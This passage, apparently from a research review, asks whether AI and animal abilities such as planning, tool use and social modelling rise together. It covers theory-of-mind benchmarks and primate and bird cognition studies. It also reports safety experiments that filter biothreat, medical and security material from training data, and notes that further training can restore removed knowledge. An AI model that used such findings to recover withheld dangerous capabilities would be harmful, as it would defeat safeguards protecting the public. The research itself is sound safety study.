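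De Haan and colleagues also reanalysed published benchmark results, which show a weakness in false-belief tests. On one benchmark, GPT-4o answered 38.5% of questions correctly when a character was mistaken and 80.5% when the character knew the truth. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100% and 0%, so part of the apparent gain on false-belief questions is a change in the model's default assumption. Averaged over both kinds of question, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68%.

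The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new social ability. Gong and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step raised their HiToM scores by about six points for DeepSeek-V3 and twelve for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning can therefore help with social questions, especially those that involve keeping track of many beliefs. But the gains are uneven, and a large improvement in mathematics does not necessarily bring a similar improvement in social modelling.

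### Benchmarks, games and cognitive tests

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on two large question-and-answer benchmarks and on dialogue games, where a model must respond to another player's moves. In Taboo, for example, one player must get another to guess a word without saying it. They also gave the models separate tests of planning, theory of mind, working memory and other abilities, then correlated the scores with those on the benchmarks and games.

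Causal and logical reasoning correlated with both the benchmarks and the games. Planning correlated more strongly with the benchmarks, while theory of mind and emotional intelligence correlated more strongly with the games. This suggests that an overall score based on written questions could track planning better than it tracks social modelling.

The evidence is weak, and Momentè and colleagues call their analysis speculative. Eight models form only 28 pairs, and two tests would have to order at least 23 of those pairs the same way for Kendall's τ to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also asked the models to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores more on some tests than on others.

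Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are similar in size and had similar benchmark scores, but they performed very differently in several games. Larger models generally did better on both the games and the benchmarks.

### Do false-belief tests measure a coherent model of minds?

Whether social modelling goes with planning may have no single answer if different social tests measure different things. The largest recent sample is from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 open models on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character moves an object, either in front of another character or while that character is away. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the object's old and new locations as the end of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the…".

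Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average model scored 56.4%, the best model 74.5% and people 82.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a clear effect once the analysis accounted for size. Scale could therefore make social modelling correlate with other capabilities, but most of these models were small and the study did not test planning or tool use.

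A correct answer still does not show how the model reached it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o applied the same understanding of people in different situations. In the first task, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or walk about 50 steps to a basket. GPT-4o was told what the character liked and believed to be in each container, and predicted which one the character would open. Across 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents, its predictions agreed best with a simple model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort.

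The second task replaced fruit with film genres and walking with waiting. A character chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. Every combination in the first task has a logical counterpart in the second, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two tasks correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from actions instead, the correlation between tasks was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

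Some difference between the tasks is reasonable, since a 90-minute wait may put people off more than a short walk. But GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each task. It often failed to predict an action from the desires and beliefs it had inferred from that same action. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from one coherent model of minds. They tested only this one model, from 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

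### Knowing what others believe and acting on it

A model can also describe someone's beliefs correctly and then fail to use the description. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews several studies that found this. Models such as GPT-4 answered basic questions about beliefs almost perfectly but often didn't use the answers when making decisions. On the SimpleToM benchmark, models were good at identifying what a character knew but much worse at predicting what the character would do next.

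A more recent benchmark, *PerSo* (2026), tests social understanding and social behaviour separately in persuasion scenarios. Within most model families, models that were better at one were also better at the other. In one case the order reversed, which is a dissociation between two parts of social intelligence. Size also affected them differently. Scores for the smallest and largest versions of Google's Gemma (4 and 27 billion parameters) differed by 10.5 percentage points on the behaviour task and by an average of about 8.4 on the understanding tasks.

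Persuasion can combine planning and social modelling, because a persuader can choose what to say by working out how it will change the listener's beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses the term "planning theory of mind" for the use of a causal understanding of other minds to plan how to influence them. As the title indicates, models can persuade without this ability, possibly by producing arguments that work on most people. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) extends the question to agents that try to change beliefs through actions as well as words. In such tasks, a success rate alone doesn't show whether a failing model misread the other person or planned badly.

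### What a study of all three would need

A study of whether tool use, planning and social modelling go together would have to test the same models on each ability separately. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles that would cover ten faculties, but the profiles they have published describe hypothetical systems.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examines whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) occur together. A simple correlation would not be enough, because both depend on general language ability, so the paper tests whether a model's theory-of-mind score predicts its pragmatic score better than measures of general language ability do. Researchers could use the same method to test whether planning scores predict social scores better than a general capability score does.

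They would also need more models. It takes about 20 models to statistically distinguish a correlation of 0.44, like the one in the data from Prunty and colleagues, from zero, and more if several are variants of the same model.

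## Can one capability be changed without changing the others?

Even a study of hundreds of models would not show whether planning and social modelling have to improve together. Two skills can correlate perfectly because every developer happens to train both, then stop correlating when a developer trains only one.

To test whether a skill can be changed on its own, researchers can withhold or add training material for it, or disable part of a finished model, and then check what else has changed. They have removed knowledge of a subject with little visible effect on other capabilities, but a practical skill such as hacking has been much harder to isolate.

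### Specialised systems

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search procedure used both to explore possible continuations. AlphaGo therefore planned at a superhuman level, but it could not read a sentence or answer a question about anybody's beliefs. It predicted its opponent's moves without representing what any particular person knew or wanted. Go hardly requires that, since both players can see the whole board.

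GPT-4o can answer many questions about what people believe, but it cannot play Go at anything near AlphaGo's level. AlphaGo has the opposite profile, so the two systems form a double dissociation, in which each is much better than the other at one of the two tasks.

The type of network does not explain the difference. *On Emergent Social World Models* mentions models that learned only chess, Othello or taxi routes. Several use the same kind of network as a language model but were trained only on lists of moves or turns.

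Specialised systems such as AlphaGo can plan within one game without language or social modelling. Planning in general may require social modelling, since a plan for a negotiation or a wedding depends on what other people will do. AlphaGo also doesn't show that social modelling can be removed from a system that has it, because AlphaGo never had the material to learn it. Testing whether one ability of a general model can be changed without changing the others requires experiments that start with broad training and change one part of it.

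### Withholding knowledge

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed some biology from this text to test whether a model could lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons but be otherwise normal. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text.

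The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents. It kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them. The strictest version discarded the rest. For the final stage of training, a milder version used a trained classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, so it discarded 5% of that stage's documents instead of 9.4%.

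The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Filtering suppressed this knowledge about as well as the best safeguards that developers add after training, and they observed no loss on unrelated tests. The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most other safeguards.

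O'Brien and colleagues had only a modest amount of knowledge to remove, because they trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The test also measures what a model remembers more than what it can do with the information.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous capabilities. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is a harder test of separability. Some of their models never saw documents a classifier had marked as medical. Others saw these documents but learned nothing from the medical words in them.

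The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two medical exams after filtering. Their scores on biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not noticeably fall. When answering health questions in their own words, the models trained with word-level filtering were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, but they followed ordinary instructions about as well.

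Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss in terms of computation. For each filtered model, they estimated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The largest filtered models used about 30 times as much computation as their unfiltered equivalents with document filtering, and over 7,000 times as much with word-level filtering. The second figure is rough because it depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained. But the ratio clearly grew with model size, so within the range they tested, larger models did not make up for the missing text by learning more from the rest.

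Separation is harder where subjects overlap, since a useful fact about poisons may appear in an article on chemistry or medicine. In an experiment on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which removes only articles classified as biology, with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The weak filter misses some biology in other articles, and the strict one removes knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

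### Withholding practice at hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download and run. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of domains. Moonshot reports gains in every domain. These gains do not show that improving one skill improved another, because Epoch's "contingent" explanation predicts the same result when a developer trains a model in every domain.

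Hacking is a more informative case because Moonshot tried to leave it out of its new model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed security material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. It also tested a similar version that kept the security material.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

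| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The full training raised the score by 57.2 points, and most of that gain remained when the security material was removed. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, or 17% of the gain. Percentage points understate the effect near the top of a test, however, and the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a fairer measure and the scale behind the ECI's formula. On this scale, the model scores −0.69 before the training, 1.45 after training without the security material, and 2.25 after the full training. Removing the material therefore took away 0.80 of a total gain of 2.95, or 27%.

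The most likely reason is that general training taught much of what the test requires. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, running programs and recovering from failed attempts will also get better at exploiting flaws. Tests of K3 before the upgrade support this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap between K3 and the best closed models more to reliability and efficiency over long tasks than to basic security knowledge. In a British and American government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. If K3 mainly lacked persistence, training on office work and ordinary programming could have improved it.

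Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material. The company built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the cuts to the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned about security. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can get better at hacking without practising it, and evidently it can. It does not show how well a model would hack if it had never been trained on material about security.

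It is also unclear whether the cuts weakened the model's other skills, such as programming. Moonshot reports that the released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That makes it a strong programmer, but the news reports on the experiment compare the two versions only on hacking and don't give the other version's coding scores.

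### Training one skill and testing others

Researchers can train a model further on one skill and test whether another improves. Most of the recent experiments test coding agents, and their results depend on how much the trained and tested tasks have in common.

A typical task for such agents is to fix a reported fault in a software project. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) cites evidence that practice at this task does not transfer reliably to writing tests or building a library of functions, although all three involve code. The paper therefore breaks coding work into smaller parts and trains agents on synthetic exercises for them, such as finding which pieces of a program depend on one another. The training includes no fault-fixing, test-writing or library-building, but scores on all three improved:

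| Test | Task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults | 25.4 |
| SWT-Bench Verified | Writing tests | 7.9 |
| Commit-0 Lite | Building libraries | 5.1 |

The gains vary by a factor of five, even within programming. If a single ability had improved, all three scores should have risen, but not necessarily equally, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how many of the models' failures a small improvement would fix. Shared demands would explain the pattern at least as well. An agent has to find the right place in a large program before it can repair anything, and the exercises trained it to do so.

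Training on one kind of work can also improve a model's performance on another. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and so has a commercial interest in such results, used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3.5-122B on long office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved coding, yet the model improved on software-engineering benchmarks and on other tests of tool use. Office work and programming both require an agent to keep track of a long task, call tools correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. The result is therefore evidence that tool use and planning carry over to new subjects, but it cannot show whether improving one improves the other, because the office tasks trained both.

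The training method also affects whether training on a given subject helps or harms other skills. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on records of software changes improved a Llama 3 model on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, lowered the average score on those tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that practice at one skill helps another when both require similar changes to the model's parameters, and harms it when they require opposite changes.

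None of these experiments has reported results on social modelling. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models, in which the reasoning models scored higher, lower or about the same on social tests, depending on the benchmark.

### Disabling parts of a model

Two abilities could also be linked because they use the same mechanisms inside the model. *On Emergent Social World Models* tests this for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning about what speakers mean. Across 48 open models, scores on the two correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than basic language scores did, which suggests that general language ability does not fully explain the link.

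The researchers then used a method from brain imaging to look for the parts of 20 models that respond to mental states. They gave each model pairs of similar stories. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out, so Tom has a false belief. In the other, a printed bus timetable is out of date, so the false information is on paper and nobody's belief matters. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit (a single number in a layer's output) and selected up to 1% of all units, choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story. They set these units to zero and tested the model again. As a control, they disabled an equal number of the units whose activity differed least.

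These are the estimated falls in performance, on the scale of the study's statistical model:

| Ability | Fall after disabling the theory-of-mind units | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatic reasoning | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Basic language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |

Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning fell together, while the fall in basic language could not be distinguished from zero. This is weak evidence that basic language was spared, because the interval for its fall is wide and the difference between the falls in pragmatic reasoning and basic language was also uncertain (0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41).

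Disabling the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance by only 0.06 more than disabling the control units did, and pragmatic performance by only 0.07 more. General damage to the model therefore seems to account for about three quarters of each drop. The extra effect was credible overall, but it came mainly from three of the eight ways of selecting units.

The shared units may not be specific to social tasks either. Disabling them also hurt entity tracking (following objects and their states as a text changes them) about as much as it hurt the social tasks. To work out where Tom thinks his keys are, for example, a model first has to track where they actually are. Disabling the units hurt analogical reasoning less consistently, so they do not support all tasks equally.

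Developers may be able to separate capabilities more cleanly than ordinary training does. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method that reserves some parameters for a chosen subject during training and sets them to zero afterwards. When the subject was biology, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did, for the same loss of other knowledge. Removing a subject from an ordinary model after training has been less successful. Rathi and Radford note that a few steps of further training can restore the supposedly deleted knowledge, and that their own filtering was ten times as resistant to such training as a leading deletion method. How separable two capabilities are therefore depends partly on how developers train the model.

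### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

The filtering experiments show that a model can lack factual knowledge in one area and still have it in others. Rathi and Radford's models learned biology without learning much medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues' models lost biothreat facts without a visible loss elsewhere. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy West Point, argues that dangerous and useful competence are the same thing, so a system that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives. The experiments show that this argument is too simple for factual knowledge.

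A model can only guess at many facts it has never read, such as which result a particular laboratory obtained in a particular year, because it cannot derive them by reasoning. The principles of a field are harder to isolate, because a capable model can often derive one from others. Skills are harder still, because they consist largely of steps that have innocent uses. For example, finding a security flaw involves reading code, predicting what a program will do with an unusual input, and testing the prediction. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary faults, so a developer who removed every example of these steps from a model's training data would also remove the examples it needs to learn programming.

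A model can also learn from the small amount of material that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Similarly, a filter that removes nearly all explicit lessons in hacking may leave many fragments of hacking knowledge in ordinary discussions of software.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This agrees with the argument, but the main experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it:

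| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material removed | Biothreat-related text | Medical text | Security text and practice tasks |
| Stage of training | From the start | From the start | Later training only |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | Up to 1.8 billion | About 2.8 trillion |
| Main test | Factual questions | Text prediction and medical questions | Working attacks, with code and a hint supplied |

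Kimi may have kept most of its hacking ability because hacking is a skill rather than a set of facts, the removal came late in training, or a much larger model can do more with the knowledge that remains. A fairer comparison would filter out security text from the start of training, then test both knowledge of security facts and the ability to attack software. It would also need models large enough to reason well, since the models in the two medical and biological studies were too small to work out much of the missing knowledge from first principles.

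A model can also get missing facts from outside sources. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was included in their input, as it would be after a web search. The filtering had not removed their general ability to read and apply a text. An agent with a search engine may therefore have a capability that a test of the model's own knowledge would not detect.

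## Do abilities go together in animals?

Researchers cannot raise a chimpanzee that lacks just one ability, so they mostly compare animals as they are. Some compare species, to see whether those that do well on one kind of task also do well on others. Others compare individuals of the same species, as Spearman did with schoolboys. The two methods can give different answers. For example, every chimpanzee might beat every lemur at both memory and tool use, even if chimpanzees with good memories are no better than other chimpanzees at using tools.

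Across primate species, abilities tend to go together, but estimates of how closely vary widely. Within a species, correlations between abilities are mostly positive but weak, probably in part because the tests are unreliable.

### Rankings of 24 groups of primates

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of published experiments. They ranked 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques) on 30 experimental procedures of nine types. The procedures, none of which were social, included using tools, moving food around obstacles, remembering where food was hidden, and reversal learning, in which an animal must switch its choice when the rewarded object changes.

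Their statistical model treats each result as a sum of three parts:

performance = general ability of the genus + its bias on that kind of test + error

Differences in which abilities each group was good at accounted for a negligible amount of the variation, less than a seventh as much as error did. These differences would have been large if, for example, capuchin monkeys were unusually good at tool use but ordinary at everything else. Great apes were better overall than every other group.

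General ability alone correctly predicted the order of 194 of 229 pairs of genera (84.7%), and adding the biases did not improve on that. Some later papers report that a general factor explained about 85% of the variance, but the share of variance explained is a different quantity, and Deaner and colleagues noted that their method does not readily provide it. They also estimated general ability from the same rankings they then predicted, which makes the predictions look better than they would on new data.

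The method could easily have missed genera that are good at one thing and bad at another. Several genera appear in only one procedure, so their performance can't be compared across procedures. When two genera each did better on a different part of the same procedure, Deaner and colleagues generally counted them as tied.

### Reports of behaviour in the wild

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, covered 62 species and used counts of published reports instead of test scores. They had five measures:

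- tool use;
- innovation, meaning new behaviour such as washing food;
- social learning;
- extractive foraging, such as digging for food or opening shells;
- tactical deception, in which one animal misleads another.

A single factor explained over 65% of the variance in the five measures. This is the most direct evidence from animals that tool use and social ability occur together, although an animal can learn from others or mislead them without representing what they believe. None of the measures tests planning directly.

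Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, points out that the social measures did not separate from the others. In an analysis that added group size, diet breadth and the share of fruit in the diet, the five cognitive measures stayed on one component and these three lifestyle measures formed a second.

Counts of reports are biased because scientists study some species far more than others. Suppose two species are equally inventive, but one has been studied ten times as much. It will have roughly ten times as many reports of both tool use and innovation. The two counts will then correlate across species even though neither reflects a difference in ability. Researchers correct for this by predicting each species' count from the amount of research on it and analysing the residuals.

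The correction changes some results. For example, macaques no longer rank among the most innovative primates. But chimpanzees and orangutans remain about four standard deviations above the primate average for innovation, and the leading tool users also remain well above average.

No such correction removes the influence of a few extreme species. According to Lefebvre, chimpanzees account for 60% of all recorded primate innovations. Three genera (chimpanzees with bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) account for 96% of recorded tool use. If 61 species scored 0 on two measures and one species scored 10 on both, the correlation would be 1.00 because of that one species. The real data are less lopsided, but a few genera must still contribute much of the 65%.

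Capuchins combine frequent tool use with frequent innovation, as great apes do. This strengthens the evidence that the abilities go together, because capuchins have evolved separately from apes for more than 40 million years. Great apes alone may count as little more than one observation, since they could have inherited the whole set of abilities from a single ancestor. But the same way of life could have favoured several independent abilities at once, so their evolving together does not prove that they share a mechanism.

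### Individual scores from seven species

Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, used results for 99 animals from seven species, including all four kinds of great ape. The animals took up to 17 simple tasks in four domains. Inhibition tasks required them to resist an obvious but wrong move, and memory tasks required them to find food after a delay. Transposition tasks required them to follow a hidden reward while cups changed places, and support tasks required them to pull the cloth or string that was connected to the food.

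Differences between species that held across all four domains accounted for 17% of the variance. Differences specific to one species in one domain accounted for another 17%, and the remaining 66% was error. Capuchins did better than macaques on support tasks but worse on transposition tasks, a double dissociation between species. Spider monkeys were by far the best at support tasks, and orangutans did especially well at inhibition.

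Amici and colleagues conclude that the primate mind is at least partly modular, meaning that it consists of specialised abilities that evolved separately. But their figures imply a considerable correlation between domains. A species' true level in a domain is the sum of a general part and a domain-specific part, and two domains share only the general part. The true levels should therefore correlate across species at 17 / (17 + 17), or 0.50. That is about the average correlation between mental tests in people, although the human figures include measurement error and this one does not. The estimate is rough because it is based on only seven species, and the general share alone has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

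The three headline results look further apart than they are:

| Study | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaner and colleagues | Rankings of 24 genera on 30 procedures | General ability orders 85% of pairs correctly |
| Reader and colleagues | Counts of five behaviours in 62 species | One factor explains over 65% of the variance |
| Amici and colleagues | Scores of 99 individuals from 7 species on 17 tasks | 17% general, 17% domain-specific, 66% error |

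Much of the gap comes from whether the data are individual scores or species averages. An individual that chooses between cups only two or three times can easily score well by luck, and averaging across a species reduces this effect. When Amici and colleagues repeated their analysis with rankings of species averages, the general share rose to 24% and the domain-specific share to 32%.

The two studies also used different tasks. Deaner and colleagues included tool use and object discrimination, at which great apes are known to excel, but almost nothing on inhibition. Amici and colleagues chose basic tasks meant to isolate one skill each. Complex tasks draw on several skills, and in Thomson's sampling model such tasks correlate simply because they have some of those skills in common.

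The seven species were also among the better performers in the earlier ranking, and none was a lemur. Amici and colleagues think this narrow range could have hidden or exaggerated a general factor. A narrow range usually weakens correlations, as it did among Spearman's university students, so it probably explains part of the difference.

Four of the six experimenters tested only one domain, so some apparent differences between domains could be differences between experimenters. But in a re-analysis of the three monkey species, all tested by one person, the domain-specific share was still 13%.

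### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Giving every species the same tests avoids many of these problems. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which has ten physical tasks and six social ones. The physical tasks involve tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding cause and effect. The social tasks include copying a demonstrated solution, using someone's pointing or gaze to find food, and recognising which cup a person is trying to reach.

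Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better than both ape species on the social ones, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). If the children simply had more general ability, they should have led on both. The comparison may favour children, though, because the demonstrator in the social tasks was always a human.

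*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports results from 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 baboons. Despite their smaller brains, the monkeys matched the apes on most of the tests. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques at tracking objects in space and at the causal tasks, but better than the baboons only at the causal tasks.

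Most of the difference on the causal tasks came from one task, using a stick to rake in food, which none of the monkeys managed. Wild long-tailed macaques use stones as tools to open shellfish, but raking requires much finer control of the hand.

Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, found the same effect in three species of lemur. The causal score is the average of four tasks, including a raking task that has only one trial and so is scored as either 0% or 100%. Ruffed lemurs averaged 64%, 77% and 64% on the other three tasks and 0% on raking, or 51% overall. Their score would have been 76% if they had all raked in the food, and 68% if the raking task had been left out.

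When Fichtel and colleagues excluded the raking task, chimpanzees still outscored mouse lemurs on the causal tasks, but no other difference between lemurs and the apes and monkeys remained. All three lemur species chose a working tool over a useless one more often than chance, for example by pulling the cloth that had food on it. Their failure at raking may therefore reflect their grip more than their understanding. Apes were still clearly better at tracking objects through space, so raking does not explain the whole difference on physical tasks.

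Lemurs did as well as monkeys and apes on the social tasks as a whole, and ring-tailed lemurs outscored chimpanzees on the two tasks labelled "theory of mind". An animal can do well on one of these two tasks by picking the cup nearest to the person's hand, without understanding what the person wants. Both research teams doubt that the tasks measure an understanding of minds, so the equal scores are poor evidence of equal social modelling.

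A different kind of test does suggest a link with general capacity. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) had 39 primates from seven species play a guessing game with a familiar keeper, who hid food in one hand. A program chose the hand. In one condition it favoured one side, and in the other two it tried to predict the animal's guess and counter it.

The researchers compared each animal's sequence of choices with mathematical models of learning, some of which represent the opponent's reasoning and some of which do not. Species with larger brains were more likely to show signs of representing their opponent's reasoning, while group size mattered much less. This fits the idea that social modelling builds on general capacity. But brain size is only a stand-in for general capacity, and seven species is a small sample. The larger-brained species also won less often,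 so the evidence for social modelling depends on the learning models being the right ones.

### Crows, ravens and rooks

The crow family and apes last shared an ancestor roughly 300 million years ago. In *The Mentality of Crows* (2004), Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that the two groups independently evolved the same "tool kit" of mental abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (anticipating future events). If a set of abilities evolved together twice, either the abilities depend on one another or animals that live in similar ways need all of them.

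Counts of behaviour in the wild partly support this. Tool use and innovation correlate across bird species, as they do across primate species. After adjusting for how much each group has been studied, crows and ravens are more than eight standard deviations above the bird average for innovation. The New Caledonian crow makes the most sophisticated tools of any bird.

Rooks belong to the same genus but do not appear to use tools in the wild. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four captive rooks a tube in which a falling stone would release a worm. The birds dropped stones in, chose stones that fitted the tube, and used one tool to get another. They also bent straight wire into hooks to lift out a small bucket of food. Bird and Emery concluded that rooks' understanding of tools comes from a general ability rather than a special adaptation for tool use.

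The rooks had first learned how the tube worked by nudging stones already balanced on its edge, so gradual learning may explain some of their success. Still, the experiments show that counting tool use in the wild can badly underestimate what a species can do. Rooks find plenty of food without tools, so they may never need them.

Eight hand-raised ravens did about equally well on the physical and social halves of an adapted version of the primate battery. But this compares only averages, and Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* that nobody analysed the ravens' scores for a general factor. Four species of parrot failed the same kind of battery. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the parrots may have guessed, since a random choice between two cups earns food half the time.

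### Differences between individuals

In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data on chimpanzees and children to see which individuals did well on which tasks. A single factor could not adequately explain the results for either species. Chimpanzees had a spatial factor and another that combined some physical tasks with some social ones, while children had separate spatial, physical and social factors. Physical and social skills were therefore more closely connected in chimpanzees than in children.

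The evidence for a general factor is stronger in cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 22 tamarins 11 tasks, and one factor was enough to describe the results. The tasks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. Multiplying two tasks' loadings gives the correlation that the factor implies between them. The implied correlation between tracking an object and tracking a social partner is 0.35 × 0.25, or 0.09, and the average over all pairs of tasks is only about 0.12.

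All 11 loadings were positive, but the method calculates each one as the square root of a share of variance, so they could not have been negative and are not evidence for the factor. A better test is how often the tamarins' general scores correctly predict which of two animals will do better on a task. They were right for 64.5% of pairs. By a rough calculation, purely random results on 11 tasks would give about 60%, because each general score is partly based on the task it predicts. Banerjee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random data, and only 2.4% of them did better than the real scores. The factor is therefore probably real but weak.

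Mice seem closer to people, partly because they usually take fewer tests. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) describes experiments in which mice took five learning tasks and the first factor explained 38 to 43% of the variance. Researchers often compare such figures with the roughly 40% found in people, but the percentage depends on the number of tests. For K tests that all correlate at r, the first principal component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K, so a share of 40% on five tests requires a correlation of only 0.25. Fifteen tests with the same correlation would give 30%. Human batteries usually contain more than five tests, so the same percentage in mice means a weaker link between abilities. Many mouse tasks also involve navigation, which would make them correlate even without a general factor.

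The choice of tests changed the result in several studies of birds. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, reversal learning, short-term memory and reaction time. All the tasks together produced two components of similar size (36% and 32% of the variance), and neither resembled a general factor. Without reaction time, every measure had a positive weight on the first component. But two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and learning picture pairs still belonged mainly to a second component.

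van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, examined this problem directly. They raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave 31 chicks nine tasks, which together produced no significant general factor. Then they repeated the analysis for all 84 ways of choosing six tasks out of the nine. Fourteen of these produced a significant factor, explaining 28 to 35% of the variance. A researcher who had happened to pick one of those fourteen sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

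Few studies of birds include a social task. Blackburn and colleagues added one to a set of tests for wild Western Australian magpies, which are not in the crow family despite their name. In the three physical tasks, the magpies had to learn which colour marked food, remember a location and choose the larger of two amounts. In the social task, a magpie watched a person hide cheese in one of eight covered wells and then searched for it.

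Among the 36 magpies that completed every task, the physical tasks all loaded highly on the first component, which explained 41% of the variance. The social task loaded only 0.29 on that component and 0.90 on a second one. An earlier study of the same population used four physical tasks and found a single component that explained 65% of the variance. Leaving out social tests can therefore make a general factor look broader than it is.

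This is only tentative evidence that social ability is separate. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant, including those between the physical tasks. The second component had a value of 1.017, barely above the researchers' cutoff of 1. On two of the three days of the location test, the birds searched no better than at random, so luck strongly affected their scores. There was also only one social task, which may have stood apart because of some feature other than its social content.

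### Weak correlations and unreliable tests

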